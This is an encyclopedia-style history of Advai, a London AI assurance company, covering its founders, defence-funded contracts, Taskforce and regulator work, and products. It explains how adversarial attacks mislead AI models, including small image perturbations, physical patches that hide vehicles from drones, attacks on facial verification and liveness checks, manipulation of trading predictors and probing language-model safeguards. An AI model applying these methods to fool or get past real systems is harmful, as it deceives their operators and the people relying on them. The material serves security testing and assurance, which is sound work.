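# Advai: founding, founders and history of a UK AI assurance company

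## What Advai does and how it was founded in 2020

Advai Ltd is a London company that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for weaknesses and sells the findings to organisations that use AI or plan to. David Sully, a former British diplomat, and Chris Jefferson, who had worked on risk systems in finance, founded it in March 2020. Its early money came from UK defence. It later took on work for other parts of government and for private firms, and by late 2025 it was working with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator.

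Advai's slogan is "We don't make AI - we break it". Breaking a system here means finding the conditions under which it gives wrong answers, preferably before anyone depends on it. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a UK government body that funds early-stage defence and security technology, repeated the slogan in its April 2025 case study, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*.

### AI assurance and robustness

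Advai provides AI assurance. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Communication matters because the customer is buying evidence that a board or regulator can use to decide whether to rely on the system. Developers and firms that deploy AI can assure their own systems, but Advai is a third-party provider, which means it checks other organisations' systems. The department estimated that the whole UK assurance market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, with third-party firms making up a relatively small part of it.

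In *From Pilot to Scale*, an article for the trade association techUK, Sully (2025) compared an assured AI system to a car. Drivers do not expect a car to handle every situation flawlessly, but they expect to know its limits and to be warned when something is wrong.

Much of Advai's testing measures robustness, which the company defines as a model's ability to maintain performance under adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs or changing environments. Accuracy is a narrower measure, since a score describes performance on the test data at the time of the test and may indicate little about how the model will handle other kinds of input.

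An online identity check is an everyday example. A customer opening a bank account photographs their passport and their face, and a model decides whether the two match. If the model learned mostly from bright, well-framed photographs and the vendor tested it on similar ones, its accuracy score will be high. But it may still reject a customer who applies from a dim hallway, because it has seen few faces in that light. The vendor reported the score honestly and nobody attacked the system, but the test included no photographs taken in dim hallways.

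A tester can look for such failures in advance by degrading pictures that the model handles correctly. Alex Carruthers, who writes for Advai's website, reports in *A Look at Advai's Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI* (September 2024) that the company manipulates images with noise, lighting and rotation to test identity systems. A tester can, for example, darken a photograph gradually to find the light level at which errors begin to rise, and the bank can then ask for a second picture whenever the light falls below that level. Advai calls this kind of work the calibration of operational boundaries. According to the *Advai* entry on identity verification in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the company also offers to test several vendors' systems before purchase for the weaknesses that matter most to the buyer.

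Adversarial machine learning, which Advai often calls "adversarial AI", studies inputs made to cause a model to fail, such as those a fraudster might use, and defences against them. For images, an algorithm searches for the small change that most damages the model's answer, and a person may not notice the change. Advai argues, in the OECD's *Advai* entry on computer vision in the security industry, that the same search also reliably measures ordinary robustness, since the tester can constrain the changes that the algorithm may make. The company gives the example of a model trained on pictures from California, which may handle fog badly because foggy days are rare there. One remedy is to add artificial fog to existing images and train on those.

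Advai concedes in the same entry that its tests do not cover every possible attack, that making a model more resilient can lower its accuracy, and that the client has to repeat the assessment whenever the model changes or new data comes in. Advai wrote this account of its own tools. The account appears in a government portfolio of assurance techniques, but Carruthers notes that the officials who run the portfolio do not endorse the methods or businesses in it.

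The company offers this work as three products. Advai Advance is an intensive review of how ready a client is to use AI. Advai Versus is a workbench where developers run the tests, and Advai Insight is a dashboard for managers without technical training. On a typical job, Advai first studies the client's AI systems, compliance duties and appetite for risk. It then connects its tools to the client's development environment and models, and sends the results to the dashboard. The tools can run on the client's premises, which matters to clients whose data cannot leave the site.

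Advai has broadened its description of itself as its market has broadened. Its entry on the government's supplier list, the Digital Marketplace's *ADVAI LTD*, begins with assurance, then describes research into manipulating, deceiving or disrupting AI through its inputs alone. FinTech Connect's *Advai*, an entry for exhibition visitors, describes an "independent AI assurance company" that measures performance, security, robustness and bias for clients in finance, defence, insurance and the public sector. The entry also says Advai cuts the time needed to choose an AI model from months to weeks, but this is a sales claim and the entry is weak evidence for it.

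### Incorporation and control

Advai Ltd was incorporated as a private limited company on 31 March 2020, according to its entry in the official company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for ADVAI LTD (12540124)*. The company lists its business there as information technology consultancy, technical testing and analysis, and research and experimental development in natural sciences and engineering. Companies House's *People for ADVAI LTD (12540124)* shows that Sully and Jefferson both became directors on the day of incorporation. They were the only directors until October 2022.

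Directors sit on a company's board but need not own any of the company. The register has a separate category for ownership and control, the "person with significant control". Companies must generally identify these people and report them to Companies House. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies* (2026) explains that a person qualifies by meeting one or more conditions in the Companies Act 2006. The main conditions are holding more than 25% of the shares, holding more than 25% of the voting rights, and having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board.

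Both founders are in this category. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, a commercial copy of register data from January 2026, names Sully and Jefferson as the company's two controllers, out of four shareholders. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, a similar copy from May 2026, also lists two controllers, each with a stake of 25% or more held for six years, which dates both holdings to the company's founding. Because 25% is a minimum, the exact split between the founders is unclear. The presence of only two controllers suggests that no outside investor held a stake that large by the spring of 2026.

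### The founders

The register does not record who is chief executive or who counts as a founder, so those titles come from other sources. There are many such sources for Sully, and they are consistent. City, University of London (2021) introduced him as chief executive and co-founder when he spoke there in October 2021. DASA called him chief executive in April 2025, and Advai (2025) used both titles in an announcement in November 2025.

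Jefferson appears less often. Carruthers named him chief technology officer in September 2024. In February 2025, EPCC's *Supercharging AI through an innovative data partnership* (2025) described him as the company's co-founder. EPCC is the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and Advai has run models over very large datasets on its machines. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Chris Jefferson*, a speaker biography that was online in June 2026, gave him both titles. The biography is undated, so it is weaker evidence than a dated announcement, though the register data of May 2026 still showed two directors who had served for six years.

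Sully came to the company from government. He had worked for the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in Britain and overseas, including negotiating at the United Nations, according to City, University of London. His techUK biography describes him as a diplomat for more than ten years and mentions technology, arms control and "future threats". According to a podcast note from Advai, he also worked for a time in recruitment, which Carruthers (2022), in *Emerging Pod E2*, calls headhunting.

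Jefferson previously installed risk management systems for global financial institutions and has a master's degree in AI and machine learning, according to *Chris Jefferson*, a speaker biography from The Anchor Group. At Advai, he leads the research team that looks for ways models fail.

Speakers usually supply notes of this kind themselves. The notes give the same outline of both careers, but they do not name any treaty that Sully negotiated or any bank that used Jefferson's systems.

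### The origin story and the early record

Advai's account of its own beginnings dates from September 2024, more than four years after the event, and Carruthers wrote it for possible clients. It misspells the name of one founder, Sully, as "David Sally". According to the article, Sully was a diplomat working on the adoption of technology across governments. He was surprised that many people discussed the benefits of AI but had little understanding of how it might go wrong, or of what to do if it did. Carruthers writes that nobody really had an answer when asked whether someone could provoke a system into failure, or how to measure the damage.

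Sully took the problem to Jefferson, who worked in a field where people measure and manage risk. They began building software to test, evaluate and monitor particular functions of individual AI systems. Carruthers writes that the Ministry of Defence was "the only entity with an appetite for these kinds of testing functions", because it is wary of all automated systems.

"Everyone was talking about AI unlocking value," Sully told DASA for its 2025 case study, but nobody was asking what happens when it goes wrong. According to his speaker biography in ISG's 2024 conference programme, he noticed a lack of AI assurance mechanisms during his diplomatic career. These accounts all trace back to the company, so their agreement adds little independent support.

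The oldest post in Advai's *Journal*, dated 31 October 2020, seven months after the company's incorporation, is about the stock market. Its author, Damian Ruck, was introduced a year later at City, University of London as Advai's chief researcher.

Ruck (2020), in *Tricking The Trade*, explains how an outsider might fool the software behind high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second. Such software has two parts, one that predicts prices and one that decides what to trade. The decision rules are fairly safe because they depend on fixed instructions and internal data. But the price predictor reads public market data, which an attacker can influence by placing buy and sell orders.

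The attack need not be expensive. Ruck calculates that even a market with 10,000 trades an hour averages fewer than three a second, so a few well-placed orders can change the data the predictor receives. He cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who designed a sequence of orders that could mislead trading systems they had never examined. He recommends training the model on examples of manipulation, keeping the algorithm secret, and choosing a simple model when a complex one predicts no better. As an alternative, he suggests hiring Advai.

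Ruck's post also contains the earliest statement of the company's purpose. He wrote that Advai "was established specifically to identify, understand and mitigate Adversarial AI attacks". That is narrower than the purpose in the 2024 story, where the founders set out to learn how AI fails in general. Ruck does not mention defence. He was pitching to traders and suggested financial regulators should take an interest too. Jefferson used to work in finance, which may explain the choice of subject, though Ruck does not make the connection.

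The next posts in the journal, from April and May 2021, covered trust in medical AI and why models do worse in real use than in the laboratory. Carruthers (2021) reports in *Cyber Innovation Den UK* that Advai also spent 2020 and 2021 in the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme that gave it mentoring and business advice.

The dates on Advai's posts can be misleading. Its post about the start-up programme is dated July 2021 but describes Advai as a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that did not exist until 2023, so someone at the company must have added to the page later. Ruck's article contains no such anachronism, but pages that other organisations published at the time are more reliable.

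Two of those survive from the autumn of 2021. The defence technology company QinetiQ interviewed Sully at DSEI, a London arms fair (Carruthers, 2021, *QinetiQ interviews David Sully at DSEI 2021*). In the transcript, QinetiQ's *TechWatch Live Q&A*, Sully called adversarial AI "only a small part of the wider problem of AI robustness". He expected that all AI systems would eventually need someone to assure and validate them. Advai told data scientists at City, University of London that October that it wanted to help them build "Robust, Secure and Fair AI that works first-time in the real world". So within about a year of Ruck's article, the company was already describing its purpose in the broader terms of the later story.

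The QinetiQ interview casts some doubt on the claim that only the Ministry of Defence was interested. Sully said that Advai had dealt directly with companies that used facial recognition and were coming under attack, and he also mentioned algorithmic trading. Private firms were therefore at least talking to Advai in 2021. He named no commercial customer, however, so Carruthers may be right about who was prepared to pay. DASA dates its first funding of the company to 2020.

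## Defence-funded work on adversarial machine learning, 2020 to 2025

Most of the defence work that followed DASA's first funding in 2020 concerned adversarial machine learning. When the University of Edinburgh announced a grant for research into the mathematics of adversarial attacks, it gave the example of a dog photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an AI system then classifies as a chicken.

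### Why a small change can mislead a model

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose such a model decides whether a picture contains a vehicle. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one means "no vehicle".

Now suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount, e. The most damaging choice is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one, because each change then lowers the score. The total drop is

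e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or e times the sum of the absolute weights. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives the model 10,000 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. Let brightness run from 0 to 1 and set e at 0.02, which is 2% of the range. The score can then fall by 2, enough to turn +1 into -1, and the model no longer reports a vehicle.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the changes cancel out. When all the weights are the same size, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the worst case. So a model can perform well on noisy pictures and still be easy to attack. Advai's OECD entry on computer vision similarly distinguishes "natural" from adversarial weaknesses.

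Most modern image recognition uses deep neural networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps in between. The effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no single list of weights describes the whole network. For a small enough change to a particular picture, the network usually behaves roughly like a linear model and the same arithmetic applies, but this approximation gets worse as the change grows. A tester therefore has to search for damaging changes, and a search that finds none does not prove that the model is safe. The Edinburgh project set out to study whether such attacks are inevitable and whether they can be identified.

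In white-box testing, the tester can see inside the model and calculate which pixels matter most. In black-box testing, the tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs, so they might try many variations, or attack a substitute model and see whether the same change fools the real one. This can happen when both models have learned similar patterns.

Advai's *Research overview* describes a black-box assessment that assumes no knowledge of the model, its architecture or its training data. The assessment relies on "transferable, one-shot attacks" and needs very few inputs and outputs. The company grades its white-box assessments by how much access the client allows, up to the full model and dataset, and says they give a more nuanced understanding of strengths and weaknesses. A military attacker would usually have only black-box access, since an enemy is unlikely to share its model or answer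 thousands of test queries.

### The first projects and Advai's explanation of its method

According to DASA, Advai's first projects developed ways to attack and defend computer vision and natural language processing systems. The aim was to confuse an AI system without people noticing. DASA's case study gives no titles, funding amounts or results for these projects, and the only date it gives for them is 2020.

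In the abstract for its October 2021 talk at City, University of London, Advai credited deep learning with an "incredible ability for pattern recognition" but listed several problems, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the examples a model learns from, and poor performance on inputs unlike the training data. It called adversarial AI "perhaps the most spectacular" of these vulnerabilities.

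In his 2021 interview with QinetiQ, Sully said people often grouped Advai with explainability tools, which try to show why a model gave a particular answer, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced it. He objected that such tools depend on the data a company has already collected, and that someone has to suspect a problem and then run an example through the system to check. Advai instead did what he called "chaos-testing", in which its software looked for the weak points itself and showed data scientists which classes, or categories of object, had a problem.

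The linear example supports part of his argument. A collection of ordinary pictures, even noisy ones, is unlikely to contain the combination of changes that does the most damage, but a directed search can find it.

Explainability tools may still help to find weaknesses. In August 2022 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, commissioned research into using explainability methods to expose vulnerabilities in machine vision, according to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2022). BidStats' *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI Systems*, a copy of the notice on a commercial site, names City, University of London as the winner. Dstl, which would soon become an important customer of Advai's, evidently thought the rival approach was worth testing. In its requirements for the project, Dstl called assurance one of the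 key barriers to adopting AI in military systems.

### One-shot attacks and adversarial patches

DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for the financial year 2022/23 lists two awards to Advai, £296,415 for a "one shot" adversarial attack on computer vision systems and £314,434 for physical adversarial patches. Both were in the first cycle of that year's Rapid Impact awards, which had seven projects worth just under £2 million in total, so Advai received about 31% of that cycle's funding.

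The one-shot contract ran from 5 September 2022 to 19 September 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2022), and the patches contract ran from 24 January to 30 December 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). Both notices list 27 April 2022 as the closing date for proposals, so Advai had probably planned the patches project before it began the one-shot project.

DASA's case study does not mention the one-shot project. The project's title suggests an attack that works on the first attempt, which would suit an attacker who cannot practise on the target.

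A physical adversarial patch is a printable pattern that makes a computer vision model mislabel or miss an object. Unlike the altered dog photograph, which is changed very slightly all over, a patch makes a large, visible change to one area. Altering the photograph requires editing the image file, but an attacker can put a patch in front of the camera without any access to the computer. The patch also has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

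Sully told DASA that the patterns could make a drone mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle entirely. Armed forces could use such patterns to hide their own vehicles, or to test how easily an enemy could fool their drones.

The published contract papers contain little information about what Advai produced. Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the patches lists five deliverables with every description blacked out, as does its *Schedule 2* for the one-shot attack. The purchase order for the patches, Dstl (2023), required monthly progress reports by email. It also barred Advai from discussing the contract with the media without written consent, which may help explain why the public accounts contain no results.

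By April 2025, Advai was finishing a second phase of the patches work, this time directly with Dstl. Sully said the company could now create adversarial textures using both white-box and black-box methods, and could make them resemble existing patterns. That would deal with a drawback of patches, since a garish pattern might fool a drone but attract a person's attention. DASA does not give this phase's value or start date, or say which models the textures fooled.

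### Defence Cyber Marvel and the ministers' visit

In early 2024, Advai served as an examiner at Defence Cyber Marvel, a training competition run by the Army Cyber Association. More than 1,000 people took part, from UK defence and government and from partner countries including the United States, Japan and South Korea, according to Carruthers's *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* (2024).

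The scenario began with the discovery of an enemy laptop containing models for detecting objects and recognising faces. The enemy could use these models to identify allied bases, equipment and troops. Participants learned how to make an object detection model fail and how to prevent such failures.

*Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a live demonstration by Captain Abbygayle Kirtley, one of the organisers. A model first learned to recognise a few members of the audience. Kirtley then used Advai's method to calculate a filter that stopped the model from recognising them. Carruthers writes that the filtered image looked unchanged to a human viewer.

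The filter altered the image after the camera had captured it, so an attacker would need access to the video feed to repeat the effect. The demonstration therefore illustrated well how small changes mislead a model, but it did not test printed patches. The detailed accounts of the event come from Advai and include a quotation from Kirtley praising the company's expertise. DASA's case study confirms the examiner role in one sentence.

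In the same article, Carruthers claims that Advai's researchers "have never once failed to find an exploitable weakness". He does not list the systems they tested or explain what counts as exploitable. Finding some weakness in a large neural network may not be very hard, so a buyer would learn more from knowing how much access the testers had, how large a change they needed and how often the attack worked.

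On 26 March 2025 Advai demonstrated its technology to the defence secretary, John Healey, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at Wellington Barracks in London. DASA reported the visit in its case study six days later, with a photograph that also shows the chief of the defence staff, Admiral Tony Radakin. DASA did not describe what Advai showed the ministers or how they responded.

The visit took place on the day of Reeves's Spring Statement, in which she announced an extra £2.2 billion for defence, according to DSEI (2025). She also announced a new organisation, UK Defence Innovation, to simplify the ministry's innovation bodies. Choosing Advai for a ministerial visit that day suggests that defence officials wanted to show off its work, but it is not evidence of how well the technology performs.

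### How strong is the evidence?

The fullest public account of this work is a case study by DASA, which funded it. DASA had good reason to publicise a success, since the government was reorganising defence innovation when the case study was published on 1 April 2025. DASA later explained in *A new era for defence innovation* that it was moving into a new organisation, and the GOV.UK entry *Defence and Security Accelerator* gives its closing date as 2 February 2026.

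The procurement notices are better evidence, but they confirm only the subjects, dates and combined value (£610,849) of the two contracts the government awarded Advai. They do not show that the patches worked. Showing that would require figures on how often a detector missed a vehicle with and without a patch, from several distances and angles, and on whether the patch also fooled models that Advai had not used to design it. The case study gives no such figures. Dstl's decision to pay for a second phase suggests that it saw promise in the first, though it has not published its reasons.

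DASA also credits its funding and Dstl's with helping Advai to build "the UK's first dedicated AI assurance capability". It does not define "dedicated" or compare Advai with anyone else, so the claim is hard to check. Other British companies did related research. In 2021 Dstl used its *Serapis Tasking Form* to ask Frazer-Nash Consultancy to study adversarial attacks on image segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as "car". The proposal was for £81,909 of work from September 2021 to February 2022. The form describes attacks on ordinary image classifiers as already well studied.

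Another British technology company, Roke, says in an undated account that it made patches that fooled image classifiers when placed on roads, walls, clothing or bags. The two examples show that Advai was not alone in this field, but neither disproves DASA's claim. The Frazer-Nash task came after DASA had started funding Advai, and a company can research attacks without having a business devoted to assurance.

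The case study makes a clearer mistake about dates when it says that generative AI and large language models "exploded onto the scene in 2021". OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, which brought them to wide public attention, until November 2022. The later date helps Advai, because it lengthens the head start that DASA describes. It is harder to judge how useful that head start was, because DASA says that Advai's early work gave it "crucial insights" into the security of language models but gives no example.

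The Ministry of Defence continued to buy from Advai. The ministry's notice *AI Technical & Data Science Support*, dated 16 December 2025, names the winners of five contracts to support its Defence AI Centre. Advai won the data science contract, and Deloitte won the one for AI assurance. The ministry received 49 tenders, but the notice does not name the losing bidders, so Advai may not have bid for the assurance work. The five contracts are worth £17.5 million in total, and the notice does not give Advai's share.

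## The move into wider government and commercial work, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023 Advai announced a contract with the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government had set up that year with an initial £100 million to study the most advanced AI models. Carruthers (2023) wrote in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, a post dated 18 October, that Advai and the Taskforce would explore the vulnerabilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the resulting security problems.

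### The Frontier AI Taskforce contract

The government described the work more broadly. Its announcement, reprinted in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), covered new contracts with Advai, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the AI company Faculty. Between them, the three firms would study how AI can improve human capabilities in specialised fields, and "risks around current safeguards". The announcement did not specify which firm would study which question. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful answers, and finding ways past them is close to Advai's usual work.

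A procurement notice almost certainly records Advai's share. According to Contracts Finder (2023), a government buyer awarded the company £122,870 on 21 September 2023, without a competition, for "Research into AI Safety regarding a unique capability Advai have". The contract ran from 25 September to 20 November. The notice does not name the Taskforce, but the dates fit. Faculty's notice from the same weeks (Contracts Finder, 2023) has nearly identical wording and a link to the government's AI Safety Summit. Both notices use the phrase "unique capability", so it may be a standard reason for skipping a competition.

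Advai's Taskforce contract was fairly small. Faculty's was worth £487,325, and the security company Trail of Bits received £406,100 to develop tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Contracts Finder (2023). Advai's defence contract for adversarial patches, which also ran through 2023, was worth more than twice as much as its Taskforce contract.

Advai's findings do not appear to have been published. The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote on 30 October, lists Advai among 11 partner organisations but does not describe its task. Hogarth promised that the team would show initial results on the first day of the summit, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which later confirmed that such demonstrations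 opened the summit in early November. Advai's contract still had more than two weeks to run at that point, so anything it contributed would have been provisional.

The Frontier AI Taskforce was hiring its own researchers, and Hogarth's report treats the partners separately. Some press coverage overstated Advai's role. Government Transformation's *Frontier AI Taskforce creates safety research team* reported that Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty would "form the AI safety research team".

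Advai won a second, smaller contract that December. BidStats' *AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists a £30,000 award for "Research Evaluation & Compute Capacity", running from 5 to 30 December, but does not describe what Advai delivered.

By 2024 Advai was describing this work in grander terms. In its sponsor's profile for a conference held by ISG, a technology advisory firm, it claimed to have "led AI safety initiatives" for the AI Safety Institute, the Ministry of Defence and major private companies. Under the two known contracts, worth £152,870 together, Advai supplied research and services to the institute and its predecessor. It may have led its own project, but there is no public evidence that it led a programme for the institute.

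### Eight entries in the government's portfolio

Carruthers announced on 12 December 2023, in *8 Advai use-cases selected for CDEI AI Assurance portal*, that the government had added eight descriptions of Advai's work to its portfolio of AI assurance techniques. The portfolio is an online collection of case studies for organisations that build, buy or use AI.

The word "selected" overstates what a listing in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* means. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invites organisations to submit their own case studies, and its page on the scheme states that a listing "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation".

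| Subject of the entry | What Advai describes |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The Advai Insight dashboard, which presents risks and test results to managers |
| Guardrails for language models | Attacks on language models, and limits on what the models may answer |
| Identity verification | A comparison of vendors' systems before purchase |
| Computer vision in security | Tests of a model that detects objects |
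| Facial verification | Attacks on a system that checks faces |
| Operational boundaries | A search for the conditions in which a model becomes unreliable |
| Regulatory alignment | A way of linking performance measures to regulatory risk and social impact |
| Risk and compliance | A way of combining stress tests with international standards |

Carruthers wrote in September 2024 that three of the entries, on identity verification, computer vision and facial verification, came directly from work for clients. But the identity verification entry reads more like an offer. In the OECD's copy, Advai writes that it "could successfully tackle a handful" of the weaknesses in such systems.

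### How the facial verification test works

A facial verification system compares a selfie with a passport photograph by using a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then calculating how similar the lists are. It accepts the person if the similarity reaches a set threshold. Many systems also run a "liveness" check, meant to distinguish a real person in front of the camera from a photograph or video.

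Such a system can reject the right person or accept the wrong one, and each error needs its own test. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a customer's selfie scores 0.90 against their passport photo. The tester adds a little camera noise and the score drops to 0.85. With more noise it drops to 0.78, and the system rejects the customer. By repeating this with many faces, the tester can measure how the rejection rate rises with noise, and can then do the same for lighting and rotation.

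To test for the other error, the tester starts with a stranger's selfie that scores 0.30 against the passport. An algorithm searches for small alterations that raise the score. If the score reaches 0.82, the system accepts the stranger as the customer. The tester records how often this works and how large the alterations have to be. Raising the threshold to 0.87 would stop this stranger but would also reject the genuine customer whose slightly noisy picture scored 0.85. These scores are invented, but Advai acknowledges the same trade-off between security and convenience in its identity verification entry.

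Advai describes the noise, lighting and rotation tests in its computer vision entry. Its *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* focuses on deliberate deception. The company tried to get past the face match and the liveness check using fake images and "feature space" attacks, which target the numbers the network extracts from a face.

The client learned which features had too much influence on the model. Advai reports biases involving beards, glasses and "sex-based features". A model that relies too heavily on glasses, for example, might reject a customer who has taken theirs off, or match two strangers who wear similar frames. Advai recommended more varied training data to correct the biases. It also rated the system against others in the industry, so that people without technical training could use the results when choosing a supplier.

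Advai does not publish the rating, the error rates or the number of attacks that succeeded. It says later improvements made the system fairer, but gives no before-and-after figures. It also admits that the recommended fixes may make the system more complex and more expensive to run.

*Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, a personal web page by philippe-753, who worked at Advai, describes what was probably the same project, a confidential black-box test of one of Britain's most widely deployed facial verification platforms. Philippe-753 writes that the strongest attacks worked but, because of a non-disclosure agreement, does not name the platform or give a success rate.

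### From tests to products

Much of this testing is repetitive, so software can do it. Once a program has been written to add noise to an image of a face or search for alterations that cause a model to fail, other clients can run it on their own models. The OECD's *Advai Versus* describes the company's testing workbench as a tool that developers can build into their normal process for producing and updating models.

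Advai launched Insight, its dashboard for managers, at the DSEI arms fair in 2023, according to *DSEI Review Highlight* (Carruthers, 2023). The company therefore introduced its main product for business users to a defence audience. Advai says that clients who are already comfortable with their AI safety can skip Advance, the discovery stage.

Public bodies can buy Advai's Versus and Insight software through G-Cloud, a government framework for cloud services. The Digital Marketplace listing, *Advai INSIGHTS*, prices a licence at £30,000 a month, or £360,000 a year, with no free trial.

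The AI Safety Institute may have bought a one-month licence at the list price. Its December 2023 contract was also for £30,000 and lasted just under a month. But the list price comes from a later edition of G-Cloud, and the match could be a coincidence. The listing alone is not evidence that anyone has paid that price.

The product still involves a lot of consulting. Advai settles a customer's requirements during the discovery stage and charges separately for changes to the platform and for support on site. Carruthers argued in 2024 that successful assurance had to be "highly customised" for the time being. Customisation may suit a client with an unusual system, but it makes the business harder to expand than one selling the same software to everyone.

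The listing also includes the claim that there are "no known market equivalents for stress testing and red teaming AI". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The claim is hard to accept because the Taskforce had hired several other organisations to test AI models in 2023.

### Which customers are public?

Advai's known government customers include the Ministry of Defence and the AI Safety Institute. None of its private customers appears by name in the public record up to the end of 2024.

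Advai's *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry*, a March 2023 case study, is about a client whose identity the company keeps confidential. The client needed a system that could detect objects in busy, low-quality images and withstand deliberate manipulation. The finance and insurance clients in Advai's later FinTech Connect entry are also unnamed.

Confidentiality is reasonable in this business, since a bank may not want fraudsters to know which system it uses or where that system is weak. It also means outsiders cannot ask a customer whether the testing helped. Advai claims to speed up the choice of a model, but in its own identity verification entry it warns that the depth of testing could make choosing a vendor take longer.

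Some well-known firms appear alongside Advai in public, but they are not necessarily its customers. The FCA names NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first participants in AI Live Testing, which is the regulator's programme. The software company Adarga announced a partnership with Advai in July 2023.

### Research links

Advai also formed ties with universities and research bodies in these two years. Advai's *Company News* dates them but gives few details.

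- On 28 November 2023 it announced a knowledge transfer partnership with the University of York. In these government-backed schemes, a university and a business jointly run a project to bring academic expertise into the business. The announcement's title does not give the subject.
- On 24 January 2024 it announced that it had contributed to a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.
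- On 15 April 2024 it announced that its researcher Damian Ruck had contributed to an AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. The notice does not specify Ruck's part in it.
- On 1 May 2024 it announced its computing partnership with the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC (2024) explained that testing large generative models takes enormous computing power, and called Advai an early commercial user of its data facility.

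Advai's contribution to the Turing Institute's work was probably modest. The headline of Advai's post refers to generative AI in national security, but the summary (Advai, 2024) concerns the assurance of AI from outside suppliers, which is the subject of a Turing report from the same month. In that report, Powell and Oswald (2024) thank interview and workshop participants. Advai filed its post under "Interviews", which suggests that it was one of them. By April 2025, DASA was crediting the company with a contribution to the institute's "framework for AI security".

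### Why did Advai expand?

Advai's explanation is that its defence research carried over to language models. This is partly convincing, because its first DASA projects covered language as well as images, and a tester can attack both kinds of model by developing the attack on a substitute model. Carruthers writes that Advai optimised its language attacks across several models with different architectures, which should make the attacks more likely to work on an unfamiliar model.

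But the techniques need substantial changes. A tester can alter an image slightly by brightening a pixel by 2%, but to alter text they have to add, remove or replace whole pieces of it, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Success is also harder to measure. A model that labels a van as a tree is plainly wrong, while deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful often takes judgement.

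Another explanation is that generative AI created civilian demand for skills Advai already had. The timing supports this. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the government announced the Taskforce the following April, and Advai had its contract by September. Ministers also wanted a larger assurance industry. The UK government's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* presents assurance as a way to unlock AI use in the public and private sectors, though this is evidence of what officials hoped for, not what companies were buying.

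Demand better explains the Taskforce contract, because the Taskforce did not exist before 2023. Advai's defence record probably helped it win the work. Generative AI explains less about the private clients, since all three portfolio entries that Carruthers traces to client work concern images. Those projects look more like a continuation of the facial recognition work that Sully described to QinetiQ in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

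## The financial regulator's contract and the company's size, 2025 to 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) hired Advai to support AI Live Testing, a programme in which selected firms test AI in live markets. Through this contract, Advai began working alongside publicly named banks in 2025. None of its private customers had been publicly named by the end of 2024.

### How Advai won the contract

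Advai was already working for the FCA when the contract came up. According to an FCA notice (2025), the regulator awarded the company £100,000 for "discovery work and options to build testing and evaluation regimes", which ran from 2 June to 14 July 2025. The notice does not link this work to AI Live Testing.

The FCA advertised the AI Live Testing contract on 8 July, in the last week of the discovery work. In the tender notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), it asked for one supplier to help it identify the main risks in firms' AI systems, explore ways of evaluating particular uses, and contribute to publications. Any supplier could bid by 4 August, and the FCA weighted quality at 70% and price at 30%. It skipped preliminary talks with suppliers because its timetable was tight, with applications from firms opening the day after the tender appeared. Advai's earlier work may have given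 it a better idea of what the regulator wanted, but the notices contain no evidence either way.

The FCA received 14 tenders and assessed seven of them in the final stage, including six from small or medium-sized businesses. The first version of its award notice, published on the morning of 8 September, mistakenly gave the number of tenders received as 141. The FCA corrected the figure that afternoon.

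Advai and the FCA signed the contract on 22 September 2025. The FCA's contract notice lists the value as £280,560 before VAT, or about £31,000 a month, for work from 23 September 2025 to 19 June 2026. The contract allowed one three-month extension, to 17 September 2026.

### What Advai does in AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing is for firms with a working prototype that they intend to put on the market soon. Ed Towers, head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes in *AI Live Testing* that the programme should help firms escape "perpetual pilots", in which they keep testing a system without ever launching it.

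Each firm goes through three phases: discovery, framework validation and testing of the AI system. Towers does not define them further. The names suggest that a firm first sets out what its system does and what could go wrong, then decides how to measure those risks, and then runs the tests.

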